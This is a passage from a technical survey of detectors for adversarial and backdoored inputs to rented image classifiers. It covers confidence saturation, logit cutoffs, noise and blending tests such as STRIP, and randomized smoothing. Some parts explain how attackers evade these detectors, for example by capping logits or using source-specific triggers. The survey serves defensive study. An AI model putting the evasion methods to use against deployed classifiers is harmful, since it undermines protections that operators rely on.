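| 64-bit arithmetic | 36.7 |

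With more than two classes, the limits apply to the top class's lead over all the others combined, which is how Barron and colleagues define the margin. The lead over the runner-up can be larger by up to ln(K − 1) for K classes. For 1,000 classes, the 32-bit limit on the lead over the runner-up is between 16.6 and 23.5, depending on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

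The margin can still be recovered from the runner-up's probability after confidence has reached 1, because floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, this works until that probability underflows to zero, at a margin of about 88. Barron and colleagues give the example of logits (9, −9, −9), for which standard software returns a log-probability of exactly 0 for the top class instead of about −0.00000003. The runner-up's probability is still about 0.000000015, and the negative of its natural logarithm is 18, the correct margin. Entropy loses only the top class's contribution, which is about 5% of the total in this example.

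Log-probabilities are safer still. Software can calculate the runner-up's log-probability directly from the difference between the logits, without storing the tiny probability, so the limit of 88 doesn't apply. A detector that receives plain probabilities and needs one minus the confidence should add up the other classes' probabilities rather than subtract the top one from 1. Barron and colleagues fix the software similarly, by leaving the largest term out of the sum and then using log1p, a library function that computes ln(1 + x) accurately for very small x.

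None of this helps if the interface rounds the runner-up too. At four decimals, a two-class output of 0.9999 and 0.0001 could come from any margin between 8.8 and 9.9. An output of 1.0000 and 0.0000 means only that the margin is at least 9.9.

Rounding also produces ties. Suppose 30% of benign inputs return a confidence of exactly 1. A detector that flags this value to catch backdoored inputs has a false-positive rate of at least 30%, and any cutoff that lowers the rate below 30% misses every triggered input that also returns 1. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, suggest breaking ties with higher precision or tiny random noise, but noise only orders the tied inputs randomly and restores no information. These ties don't affect a detector that flags low confidence to catch adversarial inputs.

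It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Barron and colleagues concede that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so the 32-bit limit is less of a concern. But the bf16 limit corresponds to a confidence of only 0.996, which is ordinary for an image classifier. An operator who can't see the hosting firm's code can at least count how many benign inputs return a confidence of exactly 1.

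### An attack that continues past the boundary

Even with perfect arithmetic, the confidence of an adversarial input depends on where the attack stops. DeepFool always stops just past the boundary, but the Carlini–Wagner attack lets the attacker choose the stopping point. It minimises the size of the change plus a multiple of this loss, where $c$ is the class the attacker wants:

$$\ell = \max\left(\max_{i \neq c} z_i - z_c,\; -K\right)$$

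The loss falls as the target class's margin over the other classes grows, then stays flat once the margin reaches K. With K = 0, going beyond the decision boundary doesn't reduce the loss any further. With K = 40, the loss keeps falling until the margin reaches 40, at which point the confidence in 32-bit arithmetic is exactly 1, even with 1,000 classes. An attacker could also set K to the margin of a typical benign input.

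Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured the high end of this range in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They ran 80 steps of PGD against normally trained image classifiers and tried to detect the resulting inputs by flagging low confidence.

| Dataset | Mean confidence, benign | Mean confidence, adversarial | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
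| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.358 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.999 | 0.010 |

Flagging high confidence instead would give an AUROC above 0.96 on the last three datasets, but it would miss attacks like DeepFool. On MNIST the AUROC would be only 0.64, probably because confidence on benign digits is already so close to 1 that adversarial inputs can't score much higher. The attack could also change each pixel by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, about three times the common limit of 8/255, and by up to 0.3 on MNIST.

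Once confidence reaches 100%, further attack steps don't change it. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, call this the masking effect of softmax. They ran BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack for 100 steps against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and averaged the outputs over 1,000 adversarial images per attack. Confidence reached 100% after a few steps, while the largest logit kept rising. BIM reached full confidence sooner than Carlini–Wagner, but its logits rose less.

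BIM continues to make progress when the softmax curve is almost flat because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full-sized step.

Images with the same confidence can have very different logits. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) turned a photograph of an arctic fox into three images that ResNet-50 classified as "radio", all with a confidence of 1. The largest logits for these images were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 52 for any class and about 23 for "radio". They put no limit on how visible the changes were, so an attacker who needs a subtle change may reach only much lower logits than 4,000.

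### Cutoffs on the largest logit

If genuine images never produce such logits, a detector can flag any input that does. Ozbulak and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each class, because typical logits vary between classes. They take the largest logits of the correctly classified training images in a class and find the 25th and 75th percentiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. The cutoff is:

$$T = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

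The difference $Q_3 - Q_1$ is the interquartile range. If the middle half of a class's logits runs from 12 to 18, then k = 3 gives a cutoff of 18 + 3 × 6 = 36. The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a few extreme training images hardly move it. The false-positive rates were very low:

| Value of k | MNIST (LeNet-5) | CIFAR-10 (extended LeNet-5) | ImageNet (VGG-16) | ImageNet (ResNet-50) | ImageNet (Inception-v3) |
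|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.009% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0% | 0.001% |
| Smallest k with no false positives | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because they seem to include the training images used to set the cutoffs. A rate of 0.004% would be less than one image in MNIST's 10,000-image test set. Still, a detector that flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 benign inputs and needs no extra queries would add little overhead.

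The share of adversarial inputs it catches is much less certain, because Ozbulak and colleagues don't report an ordinary detection rate. They generated up to 500 images per class with each attack, took the highest logit the attacks reached, and calculated how much of the range from zero to that logit lay above the cutoff. The result was 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10, and 75% to 89% for the three ImageNet models. They treat this as the approximate share of adversarial inputs detected, which would be right only if adversarial logits were spread evenly over the range. Suppose the cutoff is 50 and one adversarial image out of 500 reaches a logit of 500, while the others stay below 50. Then 90% of the range would lie above the cutoff, but the method would detect only 0.2% of the images.

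The same problem affects their conclusion that the method works better at higher resolutions. The highest adversarial logit was about 200 times as large on ImageNet as on MNIST, which alone would raise the figure, regardless of how a typical attack behaves.

A very high logit therefore exposes only over-optimised inputs, whose attack continued far past the point where the label changed. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They propose the cutoff as a first filter that takes little compute, and note that an attacker who knows about it can cap the logit. Many attacks would pass the filter without a deliberate cap. For example, the three that Aigrain and Detyniecki ran on MNIST left the top logit lower on average than in benign digits.

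The cutoff probably wouldn't catch backdoored inputs either, though Ozbulak and colleagues didn't test any. Training pushes the top logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence, so the push weakens as p approaches 1. A backdoor therefore probably doesn't produce logits in the hundreds.

The cutoff also requires raw logits, which some detectors can't access. A detector that receives only probabilities could apply the interquartile rule to the margin instead, but an attacker can keep the margin from growing by raising the logits of two classes together. When Ozbulak and colleagues did this in 2018, confidence stayed at about 0.6 while the top logits climbed and the images became better at fooling a second model. A detector that flags low confidence might flag those images, but if an attacker held the two classes at 0.95 and 0.05, the margin would be 2.9 and the entropy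 0.29 bits. Both values are unremarkable for many models, so only the raw logits would look unusual.

### What temperature scaling can restore

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. Developers use it to make confidence match accuracy, and setting T above 1 spreads out scores that bunch near 1. A detector without access to the logits can apply it by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

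With two classes, dividing the logits by a temperature T replaces the margin m with m/T in the formula for confidence. A larger margin still gives a higher confidence, so the ranking and the AUROC change only where rounding had created ties. For example, margins of 20 and 30 both give a 32-bit confidence of exactly 1, but dividing the logits by 5 gives confidences of 0.982 and 0.998, which restores their order. This requires the logits or an unrounded runner-up probability, because rescaling outputs of 1 and 0 gives 1 and 0 again.

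With three or more classes, temperature can change the order even without rounding. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The reason is that temperature changes how much the weaker classes count. At very low temperatures only the runner-up matters, so confidence ranks inputs by margin, and the first input wins by 1 to 0.1. At very high temperatures, confidence is approximately

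$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{(1)} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. It then ranks inputs by the top logit's lead over the average, and the second input wins by 1.03 to 0.67. An example in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) fits this pattern, with three images that appear in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

Researchers disagree about how much the reordering matters. Rabanser and Papernot argue that it affects very few inputs, because two inputs swap places only at isolated temperatures where their confidences are equal. This argument seems too strong, because a pair that crosses at T = 1.5 stays swapped at T = 3. Whether a pair is reordered therefore depends on whether its confidences cross between the old temperature and the new one.

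Rabanser and Papernot's experiments support their view better. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling brought confidence closer to accuracy for three kinds of model but left the ranking of right and wrong answers largely unchanged. However, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports that temperature scaling mostly improved the AUROC across 523 ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet has ten times as many classes, which leaves more room for reordering. Both studies looked at ordinary mistakes, so neither shows what happens with adversarial or backdoored inputs.

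The choice of T does not affect how the margin ranks inputs, because dividing all logits by T never changes which input has the larger margin, as Cattelan and Silva (2023) note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. They tested many alternatives to confidence for detecting ordinary mistakes by 84 ImageNet classifiers. One that worked well subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their overall size and takes the largest. For one very accurate model, EfficientNet-V2-XL, rejecting low-confidence answers could never bring the error rate below 5%. With the tuned score, it could answer 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate. A black-box detector with all the log-probabilities can compute this score too, because subtracting the average removes the constant difference between logits and log-probabilities.

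### Confidence far from the training data

High confidence can also come from inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger factors eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor, and confidence approaches 1. Temperature scaling only delays this, because it divides the growing gaps by a constant.

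The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up random noise until a normally trained classifier gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. After they clipped the pixels to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images on each dataset still had a confidence above 95%.

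*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) disputes the intuition behind such examples. It argues that deep networks on complex tasks filter inputs for task-relevant features, so most strange inputs don't produce strong features. It also argues that a digit with magnified pixel values should arguably keep its label. Results for unscaled noise suggest that the problem varies greatly between models. Detectors that flagged low confidence to separate noise from MNIST digits had an AUROC of 0.21 for uniform noise in tests by Aigrain and Detyniecki, but 0.998 for blurred noise in tests by Hein and colleagues.

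A meaningless image can receive high confidence and so pass a detector of adversarial inputs as ordinary. A detector of backdoored inputs flags very high confidence, so it can raise false alarms on benign but unusual inputs.

The known remedies change the model, so a company that rents one cannot apply them. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes overconfidence to using a single estimate of the weights and recommends accounting for uncertainty about them. Hein and colleagues retrained their classifiers to give low confidence on noise, including noise that an attacker had optimised. This also lowered confidence on adversarial images, and the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.004 to 0.778. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.034 to 0.512, which is arguably worse, because the old score was informative if reversed and the new one is close to chance.

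### Newer image classifiers are often underconfident

Most of this evidence comes from older networks, which tended to be overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were less confident than they were accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer.

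This should leave more room at the top of the scale, which might help a detector for backdoored inputs. But in a detector for adversarial inputs, it could cause a low cutoff tuned on an older model to flag many more benign inputs. Hekler and colleagues tested neither threat, so both effects are guesses.

Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016, but it can widen the gap on unfamiliar inputs. It increased EVA's gap by 0.018 on images at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. Correcting underconfidence also normally requires a temperature below 1, which pushes scores back towards saturation. If a hosting firm used T = 0.5 and printed four decimals, a two-class confidence would appear as 1.0000 at original margins above about 5, compared with 9.9 without scaling.

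## Testing whether a label survives noise, to catch adversarial inputs

An attacker who can choose where an attack stops can also choose the confidence and margin of the result. A detector that can make extra queries can instead add random noise to the input and check whether the label changes. This test is meant for adversarial inputs, and backdoored inputs will often pass it because their labels tend to be unusually stable.

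### Why noise affects adversarial inputs more

Suppose an input lies at a distance d from a flat decision boundary, and the detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, so the label survives with probability

$$P(\text{same label}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

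where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran DeepFool on CIFAR-10 images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the changes had a length of about 0.235. If a benign image is that far from the boundary and the attack overshoots by 1%, the formula gives:

| Noise (σ) | Benign copies that keep their label | Adversarial copies that keep their label |
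|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 50% |

Real classifiers tolerate less noise than this suggests. Yu and colleagues chose σ so that noise barely affected predictions on benign images, and had to lower it to 0.01 for their CIFAR-10 model, compared with 0.1 for an ImageNet model. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times that of the DeepFool change. The noisy image looks very different from the training images, so the model can misclassify it even if the nearest flat piece of boundary is far enough away.

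Distance also can't be the whole explanation. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD and measured how far the images were from the nearest boundary. The adversarial images were slightly farther away on average (0.37, compared with 0.27 for benign images), but noise still affected them in a distinctive way. The researchers averaged the model's output over many random directions and found that the adversarial images lay in narrow cones surrounded by the original class. The adversarial images were also more than ten times closer to their originals than to any other image in the dataset. Noise therefore tends to move the output back towards the original class in particular.

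### Counting the labels that survive

A detector with label-only access can run the test as follows:

1. Query the model on the input x and record the label.
2. Make n copies of x and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, clipping pixel values to the valid range.
3. Query the model on every copy.
4. Count the copies that get the same label as x. Dividing by n gives the label consistency.
5. Flag x if the count is below a cutoff chosen on benign inputs.

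Suppose n is 20 and the detector flags an image if fewer than 16 noisy copies keep its label. A road-sign classifier labels an image "yield", then labels 11 of the noisy copies "yield", 8 "stop" and one "speed limit". The consistency is 0.55, so the detector flags the image. The test takes 21 queries, one for the original and 20 for the copies. With so few copies, the detector would still flag an input whose label survives noise 90% of the time about 4% of the time, by chance.

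The eight "stop" labels suggest what the sign really was, but often no such labels appear. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, noise raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class, but never enough to make it the most likely, so a label count can miss the increase.

A detector that receives probabilities can measure shifts too small to change the label. Yu and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives a score between 0 (no change) and 2 (all the probability moves to other classes). If noise changes a two-class output from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.55 and 0.45, the label stays the same but the score is 0.8.

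### The log-odds test

Roth and colleagues also use the direction of the shift. Let a be the class the model returned and b any other class. For each noisy copy, the detector computes how much the noise η changed the gap between their logits:

$$\Delta_{ab}(\eta) = \left[z_b(x+\eta) - z_a(x+\eta)\right] - \left[z_b(x) - z_a(x)\right]$$

A positive value means that noise moved the output from a towards b. As with the margin, log-probabilities are enough to compute it.

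Some movement is normal. Noise may make most dogs look a little more like cats to the model, but hardly ever like trucks. The detector therefore averages the change over all the noisy copies and standardises it separately for each pair of classes:

$$G_{ab} = \frac{\overline{\Delta}_{ab} - \mu_{ab}}{\nu_{ab}}$$

Here $\mu_{ab}$ and $\nu_{ab}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same change for benign images of class a. Each pair also has its own threshold $\tau_{ab}$, and the detector flags the input if any class exceeds its threshold:

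$$\max_{b \neq a}\,(G_{ab} - \tau_{ab}) \ge 0$$

In an invented example, a model labels an image "dog", and noise moves the log-odds towards "cat" by 1.5 and towards "truck" by 1.2. For benign dog images, the shift towards "cat" averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the shift towards "truck" averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standardised scores are therefore 1.0 for "cat" and 5.5 for "truck". If both thresholds are 3, the detector flags the image because the "truck" score is above 3, even though the raw shift towards "cat" was larger.

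The test can also correct the label by choosing the class that exceeds its threshold by the most. In the example, the corrected label would be "truck".

Roth and colleagues tested this against 20-step PGD attacks. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, the smallest limits at which nearly every attack succeeded.

| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
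|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, five models | 99.6% to 99.9% | 0.3% to 1.9% |

These results are excellent for the attack tested, but the detector needed many queries. It drew 256 noisy copies for every combination of noise type and strength, then took a majority vote. With three types of noise, even a single strength would require 768 queries per input. Roth and colleagues report that using only the best combination and fewer copies was about ten times faster and didn't reduce performance much.

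The thresholds also came from a held-out set that included adversarial images, so the defender had some prior knowledge of the attacks. On the 7-layer network, the detection rate against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 91.6%, with a higher false-positive rate of 4.8%.

Roth and colleagues got their best label corrections from an extra classifier trained on the standardised scores of PGD images. It raised the wide network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy on benign images from 96.2% to 96.0%.

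They also claimed that an attacker who knew about the test couldn't evade it. Their own attempt at such an attack had already reduced the wide network's detection rate to 71.4%, and later adaptive evaluations overturned the claim. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences, including the log-odds test, against attacks that didn't use the model's weights. Seven of the nine improved security only marginally.

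### Simplifying or covering the image instead

Random noise isn't the only way to disturb an attack. Xu and colleagues simplify the image, which they call feature squeezing, and compare the model's probabilities before and after. They use three kinds of simplification:

- Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With 1 bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, so changing a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect.
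- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, such as 2 by 2 pixels.
- Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from a larger area of the image.

The score is the same sum of absolute probability changes, which ranges from 0 to 2. The detector computes it for each simplified copy, keeps the largest value and flags the input if that value exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only benign images, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

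| Dataset | Simplified copies | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

The threshold is much higher on CIFAR-10 because simplifying small colour photographs also makes the model less accurate on benign images. Median smoothing alone lowered its accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%. If only two classes are plausible, the score can exceed 1 only if the label changes. At a threshold of 1.14, a detector that just compared labels might therefore do nearly as well, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

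The overall detection rates are averages over nine to eleven attacks, and the rates for individual attacks vary widely. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of images from each version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 77% from DeepFool, 55% from BIM and 21% from FGSM. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM make changes too large for the simplification to undo. Each rate is based on about 50 images, so small differences between them mean little.

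The detector combines several types of simplification because the type has to suit the attack. Reducing the colour depth to 5 bits detected less than 10% of the images from a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes a few pixels a lot, while median smoothing detected at least 98%.

Feature squeezing needs only three or four queries in total, far fewer than the log-odds test. Roth and colleagues point out that it also detects many fewer PGD images, although the two teams used different models. It fails against attackers who plan for it, too. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed this with images that got the same label with and without squeezing.

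A more recent test, by Li and colleagues, slides a mask across the image and flags the image if the average entropy of the model's outputs exceeds a threshold (0.1 bits by default). On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was above 62% in most cases and 96.5% at best. Guessing would give 50% if benign and adversarial images were equally common, so the lower results are weak. The test can also require many queries, since moving a 7 by 7 mask one pixel at a time across a 32 by 32 image takes 676.

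*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) classifies an image twice without perturbing it. Both classifications use the image's embedding (the list of numbers the network computes before choosing a class), but with different measures of similarity. One measure responds to small changes across many of the numbers and the other to large changes in a few. If the two labels differ, the detector flags the image. Li and Shoukry prove that, under certain conditions, a small enough attack cannot make both measures give the wrong label.

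The detector caught 97% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, and 96% of the images it flagged were adversarial. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it caught 94%, but only 71% of flagged images were adversarial. If the test set contained equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the false-positive rate would be about 38%. A black-box defender couldn't run this test, because it requires the embeddings and some retraining of the network.

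### Turning label counts into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use label counts under Gaussian noise to build a more robust classifier. Given a model f, they define a smoothed classifier g, whose label for x is the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x. Suppose that class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class has a probability of at most $p_B$. Then g provably returns the same label for every input within a distance R of x:

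$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

If $p_B = 1 - p_A$, this becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the flat-boundary formula solved for the distance. The two match because the proof shows that a classifier with a flat boundary is the easiest to attack of all those with the same label probabilities, so a radius that is safe for it is safe for the others too.

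For example, if σ is 0.25 and at least 99% of noisy copies would get the label "yield", then g returns "yield" for every point within a distance of 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 from the input.

In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong guarantee. Even if all the copies agreed, 100 would support a radius of only about 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000. For 49% of ImageNet images, one smoothed classifier gave the correct label with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5.

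A large radius doesn't prove that the input is unaltered. Suppose an attacker changed an image of a stop sign, x, into x′, and g labels x′ "yield" with a radius of 0.58. If the change was smaller than 0.58, g also labels the original "yield", so it was wrong even before the attack. If the change was larger than 0.58, the guarantee doesn't cover the original. An adversarial image far inside the "yield" region could have a very large radius.

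The guarantee also applies only to g, not f, so it doesn't protect a company that acts on the label from f. The company could switch to g by taking the majority label over noisy copies of each image. The theorem holds for any f, but g will be accurate only if f classifies noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their models on noisy images, but a company that rents a model can't do that.

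### Benign inputs near a boundary

Some benign inputs also change label under noise, because they are blurred, ambiguous or unusual. Cohen and colleagues provide some evidence of how common this is. Their smoothed classifier abstains if the two most frequent labels have similar counts, and it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies of each. At the confidence level they chose, abstaining means the most frequent label appeared on at most 66 of the 100 copies. A detector that required 67 matching labels would therefore have flagged at least 12% of these photographs, even though the model was trained on noisy images.

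More queries wouldn't solve this problem. The abstention rate fell to 1% with 10,000 copies because a larger sample can confirm a smaller lead, but an image that keeps its label in 60% of noisy copies would still be below a 67% cutoff. The operator can lower the cutoff or use weaker noise, but either change also lets more adversarial inputs through.

Some of these false alarms are useful. Li and colleagues attribute high entropy in benign images partly to ordinary classifier mistakes, which an operator may also want to review.

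### Adversarial inputs deep inside the wrong class

An adversarial input can also be too stable to detect. If an attack pushes an image well past the decision boundary, random noise is less likely to move it back. Li and colleagues suggest that some attacks remove an image's original features and add features of the new class, so the wrong label survives even when part of the image is covered. *AEGIS* argues that measuring instability while ignoring an image's meaning makes it harder to catch changes that fit the new label.

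Yu and colleagues made their noise-resistant adversarial images by averaging the attack's objective over many noisy copies. They also had to avoid giving the wrong class too high a probability. A probability near 100% can drop further when noise is added, which increases the change that the detector measures. They therefore aimed to match the benign image's probabilities, but with the values for the true and target classes swapped.

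The proposed defence adds a second test. Benign images are stable under random noise, but a deliberate attack can still change their labels with a very small step. An adversarial image pushed deep enough into the wrong class to withstand noise should be harder to attack again. The detector therefore runs its own attack on every input and counts the gradient steps needed to change the label. It flags the input if noise changes the output too much or if the attack takes too many steps.

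Yu and colleagues tried to fool both tests at once on ImageNet, using PGD with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They set the false-positive rate to 20% for each detector:

| Attacker's learning rate | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The combined detector also counts the steps needed to reach any other class. As the attack got better at evading the noise test, it got worse at evading the distance test, which supports the idea that the two goals conflict. The combined detector can still do worse than its best component, because it needs stricter thresholds to keep the same false-positive rate.

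A detection rate of 49% at a false-positive rate of 20% isn't good enough for most uses. The designers of the defence also chose the attack, and a better one could lower the detection rate further. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector and changed each pixel by at most 0.03, detection rates were about 98% at a false-positive rate of 5%. In the same comparison, feature squeezing caught 67% of the PGD images and 30% of the Carlini–Wagner images.

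Both of the defence's assumptions are weaker on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model tolerated only a tenth as much noise, and Yu and colleagues argue that benign images lie relatively farther from the boundary because the images have fewer pixels. The lowest detection rate at a false-positive rate of 20% was 37%, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector on such data.

The second test needs gradients, so a defender with only black-box access can't run it as designed. It also accounts for most of the detector's running time, taking about 5 seconds for a benign ImageNet image compared with 0.07 seconds for the noise test. A defender could instead use an attack that needs only labels, but such attacks take many queries, and the detector would have to run one on every input it checks.

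## Testing whether a label is too stable, to catch backdoored images

To catch backdoored images, a detector reverses the test for adversarial ones and flags images whose labels are too stable when perturbed. It is hard to find a perturbation that changes the labels of benign images without destroying a trigger the defender has never seen. STRIP blends other images into the input, SCALE-UP multiplies its pixel values, and TeCo damages it in 15 ways and compares the effects.

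### STRIP blends in other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed the following test:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of N randomly chosen benign images (N was 100 in their main tests).
2. Query the model on every blended copy and compute the entropy of each output.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

In one demonstration, a model had learned to classify any image with a small square in the corner as "7". Its predictions varied when a clean image of an 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. After the square was stamped on the same 8, the model predicted "7" for every blend.

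This works because the attacker trains the model with poisoned images that come from many classes and have only the trigger and the target label in common. The model therefore learns to predict the target label from the trigger, regardless of the rest of the picture. Blending changes the rest of the picture but leaves the trigger visible, so the model still assigns almost all its probability to the target class. Blending a benign image mixes its features with those of another object, and with no trigger to determine the label, the model spreads its probability over several classes.

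The gap can be enormous. For a small trigger on CIFAR-10, the highest average entropy among 2,000 triggered images was about 0.000000008 bits, while the lowest among 2,000 benign images was 0.029 bits. Gao and colleagues set a nominal false-positive rate of 1% and got these results:

| Dataset | Trigger | Mean benign entropy (bits) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 98.15% |
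| MNIST | Image-sized heart | 0.189 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Small pattern | 0.53 | 100% |

STRIP also detected 99.9% of images with a trigger that was 90% transparent, at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.5%. When the trigger was a cartoon overlay covering the whole image, all the triggered images still had lower entropy than all the benign ones, but only narrowly. The highest triggered value was 0.0024 bits and the lowest benign value was 0.0035 bits. Most of the triggered images that STRIP missed no longer got the attacker's label, so those misses did little harm.

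Gao and colleagues describe the score as measuring how much the predicted classes vary, but the formula instead averages the entropy of each output separately. Suppose the model labels four blended copies of a benign digit 5, 3, 0 and 8, each with a confidence of 0.99. All four labels differ, but the average entropy is only about 0.1 bits, which looks suspiciously low. Averaging the four sets of probabilities first and then computing the entropy would give about 2 bits.

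So STRIP relies on blended benign images being individually ambiguous. This may be why the margin for error was smaller on MNIST, where the model stayed fairly certain about most blends. It also means STRIP needs the full probabilities and a supply of benign images to blend in.

### Triggers that blending disables

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image. An attacker can break this assumption with a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from chosen source classes. The attacker stamps the trigger on training images from those classes and relabels them as the target class, but also stamps it on images from other classes and leaves their labels correct. The model then learns to predict the target class only when the trigger appears with an object from a source class.

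Blending usually leaves the trigger visible but obscures the object, often by mixing in something from a class on which the trigger doesn't work, so the output becomes less certain, as it would for a benign image. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered and benign images still had visibly different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is ineffective here because a defender has no triggered examples to compare against. Guo and colleagues tested STRIP on source-specific triggers and measured an AUROC of 0.617 on CIFAR-10 and 0.601 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 classes.

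An all-to-all backdoor causes a similar problem. Its trigger shifts every class to a different one, for example class 1 to class 4 and class 2 to class 5. The wrong label depends on the object in the picture, so blending in other objects changes the label.

STRIP also fails on warped and sample-specific triggers. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern. Blending probably also damages WaNet's warped trigger directly, because it adds a second set of edges that the warp hasn't displaced.

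### SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values

Guo and colleagues' own method keeps the picture's content and makes it brighter. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the detector multiplies the whole image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and sets any result above 1 to 1. It then counts how many of the five copies keep the original label:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{\text{number of multipliers } n \text{ for which } C(n \cdot x) = C(x)}{5}$$

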